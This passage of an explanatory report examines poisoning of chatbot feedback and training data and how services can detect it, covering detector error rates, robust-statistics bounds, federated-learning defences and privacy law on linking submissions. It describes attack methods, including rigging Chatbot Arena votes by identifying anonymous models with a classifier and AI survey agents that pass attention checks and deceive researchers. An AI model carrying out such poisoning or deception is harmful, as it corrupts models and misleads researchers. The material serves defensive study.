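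Half of the ten combinations found no poison. The best, CVDD on responses, had a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%, so it caught about 38 poisoned examples and also flagged about 65 honest ones. The language-model judge caught about 4% of the poison. Its precision of 1.7% implies that it flagged honest examples at about the same rate, so it did no better than chance.

The results probably understate what a defender could do. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the anomaly detectors, and judging by the scores, only about five distinct poisoned instructions remained. If so, the attacker had used each instruction roughly twenty times, and simply counting repeated instructions might have exposed the attack. An attacker could avoid this by varying the wording, but the experiment doesn't show how well that attack would work or whether a search by meaning would find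 it.

### When poison is rare

A poisoning rate of 2% is high. Suppose instead that a service receives 1,000,000 submissions, of which 250 are poisoned, and that its detector catches 90% of poisoned submissions and wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones. The detector catches 225 poisoned submissions but also flags nearly 10,000 honest ones, so about 2% of the roughly 10,200 flagged submissions are poisoned.

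In general, if a fraction *p* of submissions is poisoned, and the detector catches a fraction *r* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the poisoned share of what it flags is

*rp* / [ *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) ].

When *p* is tiny, the share of flagged submissions that are poisoned depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, *f*. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% barely changes that share. For it to reach half, *f* would have to fall to about 0.02%, or one honest submission in 4,400.

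Few detectors come close to that. On data without poison, GradSentry wrongly flagged between 0.06% and 10.6% of examples, depending on the dataset. If it caught every poisoned submission, at the lower rate it would flag about 850 of the million submissions, 29% of them poisoned. At the higher rate it would flag more than 106,000, about one in 430 of them poisoned. The 0.06% rate is a rough estimate because it comes from three mistakes in 5,000 examples.

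The consequences depend on what the service does with the flagged submissions. If it only drops them from training, losing 1% of its data probably won't hurt the model much. If staff review them at a minute each, they will spend about 170 hours looking for 225 poisoned submissions, which they may not recognise. Suspending the users who sent the flagged submissions would punish mostly innocent people.

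A second test would help a great deal if it made different mistakes from the first. Two independent detectors with the same error rates would both flag about 200 poisoned submissions and only 100 honest ones. But two tests of content are unlikely to be independent, because the same unusual text tends to trigger both. For services that keep account histories, the history of the account behind a submission is a more promising second test.

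The pool can also supply the missing evidence. If the 10,000 false alarms were scattered over thousands of subjects, while 225 flagged ratings all praised one little-known vitamin brand, the brand would stand out. The low share of poison among flagged submissions is therefore less of a problem when an attack is concentrated. The operator would still have to decide whether the brand had hired someone to submit the ratings or customers actually liked it.

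### Honest people who look unusual

False alarms affect some honest users more than others. Suppose that 20,000 of the million submissions come from people who write in a regional dialect, and that the detector wrongly flags 30% of them because their spelling is unfamiliar. Those 6,000 submissions make up most of the 10,000 false alarms. Other honest users lose only about 0.4% of their submissions, and the overall rate is still 1%, so the detector's headline figures don't show the problem. If the service recalculates what is normal from the remaining submissions, the dialect will look even more unusual in the next round.

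Sincere minority opinions are even more likely to be wrongly flagged than unusual spelling, because the detector is designed to find small groups of submissions that push the model in an uncommon direction. For example, the people most likely to correct a chatbot about a rare disease are the few who have it. They may use the same terms, link to the same patient group and all respond in the week after that group mentions the chatbot in a newsletter. A detector that relies on content and timing would classify their corrections as a coordinated campaign.

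Filtering can change the verdicts a system learns even when no one is attacking it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied people who rate chatbot answers for harm. When they removed the raters with the most inconsistent ratings, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many inconsistent ratings do not express real preferences, so removing them may well be an improvement. It is still a large change in what the model would learn, and its size depends on where someone sets the filter's threshold. A service can make filtering fairer to different groups by comparing submissions only with others in the same language or on the same subject, and by checking what share of each group's submissions it discards. Neither remedy will work well for very small groups, because they have too few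 submissions.

### Machine-written submissions

Language models make it easy to produce hundreds of fluent, distinct submissions, which undermines both perplexity filters and searches for copied text. The best evidence on how well defenders can recognise such submissions comes from online surveys, where researchers have compared AI agents with known human respondents.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent from a general-purpose model and a prompt of about 500 words. The agent takes on an age, income, education and home state, remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which surveys include to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood also showed that a user could instruct the agent to shift a poll's results in a chosen direction,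 which amounts to data poisoning.

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors easily recognised careless use of AI but did little better than chance against agents of this kind, which imitated a whole respondent. The agents still left clues in how they behaved over the course of a survey, and a simple combination of those clues clearly beat the best text detector. To use such clues, a service has to know which answers came from the same respondent, and it can't know this when submissions are unlinkable.

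A later test had more hopeful results, but its methods went well beyond checking content. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 checks on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. The best check measured typing: speed, rhythm, the number of keystrokes and suspicious pasting. It flagged none of the people and caught every agent that worked without human help, except one built with full knowledge of the checks. The researchers combined it with four other checks, including questions that machines answer too well and instructions visible only to machines. On the seven platforms studied, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five checks, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.

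Researchers disagree more about how often people use AI agents to take surveys than about what the agents can do. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study funded by the survey company Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. The study also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that Westwood's warnings overstate the danger.

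A poisoner may be more willing than a survey cheat to pay for an agent that evades detection, because a poisoner does not need to profit from each submission. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the agent that evaded every check took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, for a payment of $1. The team reasonably concluded that nobody could earn money that way. At that price, a vitamin seller could make a hundred submissions for $623, a modest advertising budget, and rating a chatbot's answer takes far less work than completing a survey.

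Machine-written text isn't good evidence of bad intent either. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some were probably passing off a chatbot's answer as their own, but people also use chatbots to translate or correct their grammar. A service that rejected everything a machine had helped to write would lose many honest contributors, and people writing in a second language would probably be among the most affected.

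The checks that still work therefore tend to collect more information about the contributor. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends tracking keystrokes, and *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study that used network addresses typical of AI agents' servers as a warning sign. Typing rhythm can help identify a person, and a network address is a rough identifier. A service could analyse the typing on the user's device and send only a pass or fail, but then it would have to trust software that the attacker controls. Even with a full recording of the typing, a chatbot rating gives the service much less to analyse than a survey does, because the rating is often just one short question and a click.

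## What linking one contributor's submissions adds

A service needs only a lasting pseudonym, not a name, to see that the vitamin seller's 300 ratings share a source. The simplest use of that link is to count each account only once. Suppose 100 customers have each rated one answer about the brand, and 40 of them gave a thumbs-up. If the seller adds 300 thumbs-up, approval rises from 40% to 85%. If the service first averages each account's ratings and then averages across accounts, approval rises only to 40.6%, and the seller would need 300 accounts to reach 85%. A service can do better by checking whether each account's ratings, taken together, look like an honest person's.

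### How much a shared source is worth

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how much this kind of checking can achieve. In their model, each source supplies *k* samples, such as *k* ratings. A fraction ε of the sources are malicious and may send anything, even after seeing everyone else's data. The rest draw their samples from the same distribution *p*, which for ratings is the true split between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The service produces an estimate *p̂*, and its error is the sum of the differences over all the options:

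‖*p* − *p̂*‖₁ = Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ|.

With two buttons, this is twice the error in the share of thumbs-up.

They proved that no method can guarantee an error below

ε / √(2*k*),

even with an unlimited number of sources. They also found a method whose error is of order ε/√*k*, which matches the limit apart from a constant factor. If 5% of sources are malicious, the limit works out as follows.

| Linked ratings per source | No method can guarantee an error below | Two honest approval rates that attackers can make indistinguishable |
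|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 48.2% and 51.8% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 49.4% and 50.6% |
| 100 | 0.35% | 49.8% and 50.2% |

The last column comes from the proof, which constructs two possible worlds. Honest people approve at the lower rate in one and at the higher rate in the other, and in each world the attackers add whatever ratings make the combined data identical. The service cannot tell which world it is in, so its estimate will be off by at least half the gap between the two rates in one of them. When each source gives a single rating, the true limit is slightly worse than the table shows. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a simpler argument that the limit is ε, or 5%.

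Linking helps because it leaves an attacker less room to hide. Suppose honest people approve of half the answers, and each source gives 100 ratings. By chance alone, an honest source's share of thumbs-up varies with a standard deviation of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *k* ) = √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 ) = 5 percentage points,

where *p* now stands for the approval rate. A source that gives 100 thumbs-up is ten standard deviations above the average, and any sensible method will discard it. To escape notice, it has to stay at around 60%. If 5% of sources do that, they raise the average by 5% of ten points, or half a point. With one rating per source, every source is at either 0% or 100%, and both are perfectly ordinary. The attackers can then all press thumbs-up and raise the average by 2.5 points. The room to hide shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, and the attackers make up a fraction ε of the average, which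 is where ε/√*k* comes from.

Because of the square root, the first few links also help the most. Going from one linked rating to ten lowers the limit by about two thirds, and lowering the new limit by two thirds again takes a hundred linked ratings. A service that gives users a new pseudonym every day can therefore keep much of the benefit if people rate several answers a day.

Qiao and Valiant's own method is of little practical use. They proved that it works only when fewer than one source in 900 is malicious, which rules out the 5% example, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of options. Jain and Orlitsky found a fast method that tolerates up to 40% malicious sources. For a given set of options, it calculates the share of each source's samples that fall in the set and takes the median across sources. A source near the median scores zero, and one further away scores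 the square of its distance. The method searches for a set of options on which the sources differ by more than chance would explain. It then removes sources at random, with high-scoring sources more likely to be chosen, until the total score is low. Each removal has at least a 95% chance of removing a malicious source. The method repeats this process until no suspicious set remains, then averages the remaining sources.

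They proved that the error is at most

100 ε √( log(1/ε) / *k* ).

The factor of 100 makes this a weak guarantee. If 5% of sources are malicious and each source submits 100 ratings, it allows an error of 87%, whereas attackers could cause an error of about 10% at most if the service averaged all the ratings. The method did far better in simulations with 1,000 samples per source and 40% of the sources malicious, where it was nearly as accurate as an estimator given a list of the sources to ignore. The most damaging attackers shifted their data by a moderate amount, because large shifts were easy to detect and small ones did little harm.

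*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extended the approach to continuous data and to training classifiers, though it gives fast algorithms only for some simple cases. None of this work covers anything as complicated as a chatbot's reward model, but linking would probably help there for the same reason, which is that a contributor has to look normal across all their submissions at once.

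### When honest people differ, and when accounts are cheap

The theorem assumes that honest sources are alike, which is a strange thing to assume about opinions. Qiao and Valiant also considered honest sources whose distributions differ from *p* by up to η, and the limit then becomes

2η + ε / √(2*k*).

Linking does not reduce the first term. If honest people's approval rates can be ten points from the target, the limit is at least 20%, or ten points of approval. This is a worst case in which all the honest sources lean the same way. A shared lean doesn't matter for a service that only needs the average opinion of its own users, because the average already includes it. But the spread among those users still makes attackers harder to detect, since an account that approves of 80% of answers might belong to an attacker or to someone easily pleased. Linking should therefore work best on questions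 where honest people mostly agree.

The more serious problem is that the theorem applies to sources, while the service can only identify accounts. If there are 950 honest accounts and 50 malicious ones, each with 100 ratings, the malicious share is 5% and the limit is 0.35%. If the attacker instead submits the same 5,000 false ratings from 5,000 new accounts, 84% of the 5,950 accounts are malicious, and no method can give a useful estimate once malicious sources outnumber honest ones. The service could go back to treating every rating separately, which would return the malicious share to 5%, but then *k* is 1 and the limit is back at 3.5%, the same as without linking.

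The service could also ignore accounts with fewer than 100 ratings. That would defeat this attack, at least until the attacker built up accounts with longer histories, but it would also exclude most honest people. In one large dataset from Chatbot Arena, the public ranking of chatbots, users cast an average of only 3.5 votes each. If every source in the 5% example gave 3.5 ratings, the limit would be 1.9%. So the gain from linking depends on how much honest people contribute and on how difficult or expensive it is for an attacker to get another account. Making accounts harder to get needn't require people to give their names, since some systems can ration accounts or submissions without learning who holds them.

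### One voter's record on Chatbot Arena

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, put figures on these costs. Their team included Chatbot Arena's developers. A visitor to the site writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. It converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

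1 / ( 1 + exp[ −(*Q*ᵢ − *Q*ⱼ)/*s* ] ),

where *Q* is a model's score and *s* sets the scale.

The team found an easy way to identify the models, even though the site hides their names to prevent favouritism. An attacker picks a prompt, collects 50 answers to it from each model and trains a simple classifier on the words in them. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier recognised most target models with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then sends the prompt to the site repeatedly and votes for the target whenever it appears.

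The team simulated this attack on a record of 1,670,250 real votes by 477,322 users. Of the eight possible one-place moves within the top five models, six took fewer than 1,000 false votes, and the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. Lifting the second-placed model to first took 696 false votes, about 0.04% of the total. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move, and the lowest-ranked one tested rose four places with 381 false votes.

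*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform, not the visitor, chooses which two models appear, so an attacker needs far more prompts than votes. The 696 votes required about 45,000 prompts. Spread over 200 accounts, that would be an unremarkable three or four votes per account, but also 225 prompts. A service that links only votes would miss this, while one that also links prompts would have a good chance of spotting it.

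Huang and colleagues also propose a test of whether one user's votes, taken together, look honest. The service estimates from past data how likely an honest user is to cast each possible vote. For a user with votes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it calculates

*T*(*x*) = −2 Σ ln Pr(*x*ᵢ | honest),

which is large when the votes are improbable. It then simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and finds the fraction whose *T* is at least as large. If that fraction is below 1%, it flags the user.

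Suppose honest users prefer the weaker of two models 20% of the time. One such vote is not suspicious. The probability that an honest user casts three in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%, which is already below the threshold. After ten in a row, *T* is about 32, compared with an average of 10 for honest users. If the service could not link these ten votes to each other, each would look ordinary.

In the team's experiments, the test caught an attacker who always voted for the target and chose at random when neither model was the target. It missed one who used the public leaderboard to vote for the higher-ranked model in those other pairings. Such an attacker looks honest nearly all the time, since the target seldom appears. The threshold is also set so that about 1% of honest users fail the test, which would be nearly 4,800 people in this dataset.

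To catch the more careful attacker, the team suggests publishing slightly wrong scores. The service adds random noise to the leaderboard, and then checks whether a user's votes fit the false scores better than the true ones:

Λ(*x*) = Pr(*x* | false scores) / Pr(*x* | true scores).

An attacker who copies the leaderboard also copies its errors, while an honest visitor judges the answers and has no reason to repeat those errors. Adding more noise to the leaderboard exposes the attacker sooner but moves models further from their correct ranks. This seems a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish a ranking, because every honest reader would see a less accurate one.

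None of these tests stops an attacker with enough accounts, so the team asks instead what an attack would cost:

cost = ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × *c*_account + *N* × *c*_action + *c*_detector.

*N* is the number of actions the attack needs, *m* is the number one account can take before the service blocks it, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. *c*_account is the price of an account, *c*_action is the cost of each action, and *c*_detector is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the target model. With no defences, one account is enough, and the attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier.

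At an invented price of $1 per account and a limit of 100 prompts each, the attack with 45,000 prompts would need 450 accounts and cost an extra $450. If each account cost $5 and could send only ten prompts, the attacker would need 4,500 accounts and pay an extra $22,500. The two defences multiply each other's effect, so the attacker still pays little extra if accounts are nearly free or if each one can vote without limit.

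The last two terms of the formula don't involve accounts, so the site could raise them without linking votes to each other. For example, it could reject prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then have to train a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. On these figures, that is a stronger defence than either account limit. It would fail against a company promoting its own model, though, because the company could hide a watermark in the model's answers and recognise them without a classifier.

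Huang and colleagues consider a login requirement the most effective way to raise the price of an account, but they warn that people may use the site differently once they no longer feel anonymous. If people stop asking about their health or their employer, the remaining votes will represent real use less well, so requiring an identifier can distort the data even if no one attacks the site. When the study came out in January 2025, the site already limited how often people could vote and looked for malicious users, and it was adding a login.

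Before that, the site had relied on a weaker identifier, the network address. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) report in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that it capped daily votes per address and compared each address's votes with past patterns. They point out that an attacker could evade this by changing addresses. They also got a script past the site's bot checks in October 2024, casting only tied votes to avoid distorting the ranking. In their simulation, an attacker with 10% of the votes raised each of three models by at least four places.

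Zhao and colleagues also suggest linking each person's votes to find people who vote carelessly. A random vote is hard to tell from a sincere one because sincere people disagree so much. Even four computer science students with clear instructions and unlimited time agreed little when judging answers to open-ended questions. But people's overall rankings of models tend to be more alike than their individual votes. Someone whose overall ranking resembles nobody else's may not be paying attention, or may just have unusual taste.

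### Comparing participants that train a shared model

In federated learning, each device, such as a phone, trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting changes, called an update. The server combines updates from many devices, sends out the improved model and starts another round. An update is a long list of numbers, so the server can't read it as it could a prompt. One of the few checks it can run is to compare updates with each other.

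In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) show how badly a server can do without such a check. Ten honest participants, each with examples of only one digit, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers then added fake participants whose pictures of the digit 1 were labelled 7. With one fake participant, the model classified 36% of 1s as 7s. With two, the figure rose to 96%, because the fakes outnumbered the only honest participant who had any 1s.

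Their defence, FoolsGold, relies on the fact that fake participants with a common goal push the model in the same direction. The server adds up all the updates Δ that participant *i* has sent so far:

*H*ᵢ = Σₜ Δᵢ,ₜ.

It then calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of participants,

cos(*H*ᵢ, *H*ⱼ) = *H*ᵢ · *H*ⱼ / ( |*H*ᵢ| |*H*ⱼ| ),

which is 1 when two totals point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Each participant's influence on the model is roughly 1 minus their highest similarity to anyone else, with some adjustments to protect honest participants who happen to resemble an attacker. In one experiment, ten honest participants faced 990 fake ones, and the attack failed.

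This partly solves the problem of accounts being easy to create. FoolsGold infers from participants' behaviour which of them share an owner, since the pseudonyms don't reveal it. Fifty accounts promoting the same vitamin brand would resemble each other in much the same way, but so would fifty sincere customers. In one experiment, FoolsGold wrongly treated an honest participant as the attacker's accomplice.

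Keeping the running total *H*ᵢ requires a pseudonym for each participant that lasts throughout training, but not a name. The total helps because each update reflects a small random sample of the participant's data, and adding up many updates averages out the randomness. When Fung and colleagues made five attackers' updates especially noisy, the attack succeeded without the running totals and failed with them. But they ran most of their experiments without the totals, comparing only the updates within a single round, and still stopped most attacks. That version requires the server to receive each update separately, but it doesn't need a record of who sent what in earlier rounds. A protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates would rule out both versions.

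FoolsGold does worst against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. Attackers who know how it works can also calculate how similar their own submissions are and send poison only when the similarity is low. With a strict enough similarity limit, though, they needed at least ten fake participants for every honest one who opposed them. FoolsGold also scales poorly, according to *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), because it has to store participants' models and compare every pair. A million participants would require about 500 billion comparisons.

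*FLDetector* (2022) instead checks whether each participant's behaviour is consistent over time. The server predicts a participant's next update from their earlier ones, measures the mismatch *d* between the prediction and the actual update, and averages it over the last *N* rounds:

*s*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢ,ₜ.

A high score marks the participant as suspicious. This method works without names, but it needs a lasting pseudonym for each participant, because a participant who gets a new one each round has no past to predict from.

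Its record is mixed. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that it often failed to identify attackers when honest participants held different kinds of data, as they normally do on people's phones. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports more broadly that detectors of this kind often flag honest participants, especially when some attackers sabotage the whole model while others have a specific target. Both are versions of the problem with η, because a contributor's history is less informative when honest people differ more from one another.

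Histories may be more useful once someone has noticed the damage. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* also tests a method called FLForensics, which starts from an input that the poisoned model gets wrong and works backwards to the participants responsible. It identified them almost perfectly in every experiment. The server can search its records for the cause of a specific error, much as the influence functions rank ratings by their effect on one vitamin brand. But it must have stored participants' updates, and the pseudonym attached to each, since before anyone suspected an attack.

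### Grouping data by where it came from

A service may not need to link submissions to individuals if poison tends to come from particular sources. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues group training data by a feature of its origin, such as device, software version, location or user account. They discard a group if the model does better on trusted test data without it. Removing a whole group of poisoned examples may make an obvious difference, while the effect of removing just one is usually too small to measure.

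The label also helps when the service has no trusted data. If it sets aside some submissions as a test, the poisoner will have contributed to those too. In an example from Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the poison from the training data lowered the test score from 82% to 78%, because the test contained some of the same false answers. When they also removed the poisoned source's data from the test, the score rose to 93%. A service can do this only if it knows which training and test items come from the same source.

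Their main experiments simulated networks of devices, some of which sent only poison, and used trusted test data. When each device sent ten items and 10% of the devices were compromised, the model's accuracy was 68% without a defence and 80% with grouping. Removing all the poison would have raised it to 87%. When each device sent 50 items, however, grouping lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%. The team attributes such losses to false alarms, which do more harm when each discarded group contains more honest data. With 30% of the devices compromised, grouping raised accuracy from 50% to 73%.

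These attacks aimed to make the model worse overall, and an accuracy test can still miss a narrow attack. The method also assumes that sources don't collude, so a seller who spread 300 ratings over many groups might not make any one group look harmful. It requires retraining the model once for each group, which would be impractical for a large chatbot if each of a million accounts were its own group, but might be manageable with twenty broad groups.

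Broad groups are also better for privacy. A software version shared by 50,000 people reveals very little about any of them, and the service can discard every submission from that version without identifying anyone. However, this discards the honest majority's submissions along with the poisoner's. Combining labels makes the groups smaller, so the service loses less honest data, but a rare combination can single out one person, as a device fingerprint does.

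## What privacy promises and data protection law allow

Many services have promised not to keep links between a contributor's submissions, but what they can keep depends on the exact wording of the promise. A company that promises to remove account numbers may still be free to replace each one with a permanent random number, which works just as well for most detectors. But European law treats data with such a number very differently from anonymous data.

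### What four companies promise

When someone rates an answer from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years. In *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for business customers, Anthropic promises to de-link this feedback from user and customer IDs "before it's used" and not to combine it with the user's other conversations. As of December 2025, the consumer page of the same title included the same promises but mentioned only the user ID.

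According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years. By default, the originals stay in the account for 18 months, and Google may use them to protect itself, its users and the public. Users can turn this storage off, but Google still keeps their chats with the account for 72 hours.

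OpenAI promises less. It says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on the whole conversation when a user rates an answer, even if the user has opted out of training. It takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but does not mention removing the link between a conversation and the user's account.

Apple makes different promises for different data. *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says that Apple stores transcripts of requests to Siri, its voice assistant, under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not tied to the user's account. In 2019, Apple kept Siri data linked to a random identifier for six months (Apple, 2019). For Genmoji, a feature that draws emoji from a description, Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a certain phrase, and the devices sometimes give a random answer instead of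 the true one. Apple receives the answers without a network address or any ID that could be linked to an account.

| Data | Checks the wording rules out | Checks it allows | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rated conversations | Comparing a rating with the user's other conversations | Content, and effect on the model | Whether screening may come before de-linking, and whether a random number replaces the ID |
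| Google, reviewed Gemini chats | Tracing a reviewed copy to an account | Content, and the account's stored chats | Whether one person's reviewed chats share a random number |
| OpenAI, rated conversations | None | Any, with or without linking | Whether and when it removes account IDs |
| Apple, Siri transcripts | Following an account, or one identifier for a whole day | Content, and requests made within minutes of each other | Whether security checks happen before storage |
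| Apple, Genmoji answers | Examining one device's answers | Totals | Whether anything limits the answers from a device that an attacker controls |

Anthropic's promise depends heavily on what counts as using the feedback. The company lists research, studying user behaviour and training as uses, but doesn't say whether security checks count. If they don't, Anthropic could count each account's ratings before removing the IDs. That count would not combine anyone's feedback with their other conversations, but checking whether all of an account's rated conversations promote the same product probably would, since each is another conversation by the same user.

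The conversations Anthropic stores include any custom style or preferences the user has set, which could also act as an identifier. Suppose the vitamin seller has told Claude to answer "in two sentences, for a pharmacist in Leeds". If that instruction is stored with all 300 ratings, a simple search for repeated text would group them, even without an account ID. The search would also group the ratings of an honest pharmacist in Leeds.

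Google takes the opposite approach to feedback. When someone who has turned off storage sends feedback, Google collects it with context that can include the last 24 hours of that person's chats. A reviewer might therefore see that the vitamin seller asked nearly the same question ten times that day. This resembles a pseudonym that lasts a day, though Google doesn't say in its notice whether it can connect one day's feedback with the next.

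The Genmoji system makes attacks harder to trace. Apple says hundreds of people must use a term before it can discover the term, but one person sending hundreds of false answers would look the same. Apple's archived *Differential Privacy Overview* describes a limit of one or two contributions per user a day for several features, because many noisy answers from one person could together reveal their true answer. Such a limit also slows down a poisoner, provided the device enforces it.

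Statistics that don't identify anyone can still involve some linking. Apple says in *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025) that it may correlate some usage data across one person's devices, in a way that does not identify that person to Apple.

### Pseudonymous and anonymous data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. Pseudonymised data is still personal for an organisation that holds the additional information.

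Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. Those means include singling the person out.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, interprets the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In its view, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A service that bans pseudonym 4471 has therefore identified the person behind it, even if it never learns the person's name. A service that finds 300 ratings under one random number and gives them less weight has done much the same. By contrast, a service can delete every rating that mentions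 a vitamin brand without telling one person from another.

The EDPB proposes three tests for anonymity:

- *No Record Isolation*: the data contains no unique combination of values that relates to a single individual.
- *No Linkage*: nobody can connect the data with other data about the same individual.
- *No Inference*: nobody can use the data to work out something specific about an individual that general knowledge would not reveal and that could affect that person's rights or interests.

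Data that passes all three is safely anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further. A record here means everything in the data known to relate to one individual, and the more it contains, the more likely it is to be unique. A single thumbs-up is the same as millions of others, but a list of 300 answers that one person rated is almost certainly unique. So the long histories that help a detector most are also the hardest to make anonymous.

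Under the EDPB guidelines, a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. If one rated conversation in a million identifies its author, the service has to treat the whole set as personal data unless it handles that conversation separately. The service also should not describe data as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. "De-linked" is a more modest term because it describes what the service did to the data without claiming that users can't be identified.

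### Whose point of view counts

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this in a case about Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them. It then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told their writers that it would.

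The CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises three findings. First, a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so a regulator need not analyse its content or effects to show this. Second, pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. Third, the duty to tell people who will receive their data is judged from the point of view of the organisation collecting it, at the time of collection. The SRB therefore had to tell people about the transfer to Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court sent the case back to a lower court for a new decision.

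The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation the same way. A thumbs-down is also an opinion, so even if it reveals little, it presumably relates to the person who gave it, which would make it personal data for anyone who can identify that person.

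A chatbot company gains little from this ruling if it can still trace ratings to accounts. Hiring a contractor to look for poisoned data does not change the data's status, because the EDPB says that data handled on a company's behalf must be judged from the company's point of view. If the company can identify the users, the data is also personal for the contractor, even if the contractor sees only codes. The same coded ratings might not be personal data for an independent research group that received them.

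Deleting the codes does not always make the data anonymous either. Under the EDPB's January 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, the data must also meet the conditions for anonymity. The EDPB was still working on those guidelines in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

### Deletion requests without an identifier

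Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company generally doesn't have to keep submissions linked to people just so that they can ask it to delete their data. If an organisation doesn't need to identify people for its purpose, it need not keep or collect extra information only to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, that person's rights to see, correct or delete data generally don't apply, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. A user could perhaps do this by pasting in the conversation and asking the company to find the copy.

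Removing the link between submissions and accounts can also prevent honest users from having their data deleted. Google says that when people delete their Gemini activity, it does not delete chats that reviewers have already seen, because those chats are no longer connected to an account. Without that link, a company that finds one false rating also can't find and remove everything else from the same source.

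### Why hashing does not help

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, on the grounds that it deceived its customers. In a 2024 post titled *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, FTC staff also warned companies not to treat hashed data as anonymous. Hashing turns data, such as an email address, into a string of characters that is hard to convert back.

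Hashing the same email address always produces the same string, so the string can be used to track a person just as well as the address. Someone with a list of addresses can also hash them all and look for matches. In a 2023 case against the online counselling service BetterHelp, the FTC alleged that the company had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, which could match them with its own users.

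A service that hashes its account names replaces them with lasting pseudonyms. Its detectors work almost as well with these pseudonyms, but the service should not call the data anonymous.

### Recognising people from what they write

A rated conversation may reveal who wrote it even if it has no account ID or hash. People tell chatbots about their jobs, families and illnesses, and a few of these details together can fit only one person. Removing names and phone numbers leaves many of them in place. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical questions.

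AI agents can now identify some people from anonymized text. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li examined interviews that Anthropic had published without the participants' names. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, and in some cases to a single person. The share would probably be lower among ordinary chatbot users, because scientists describing their research are unusually easy to find.

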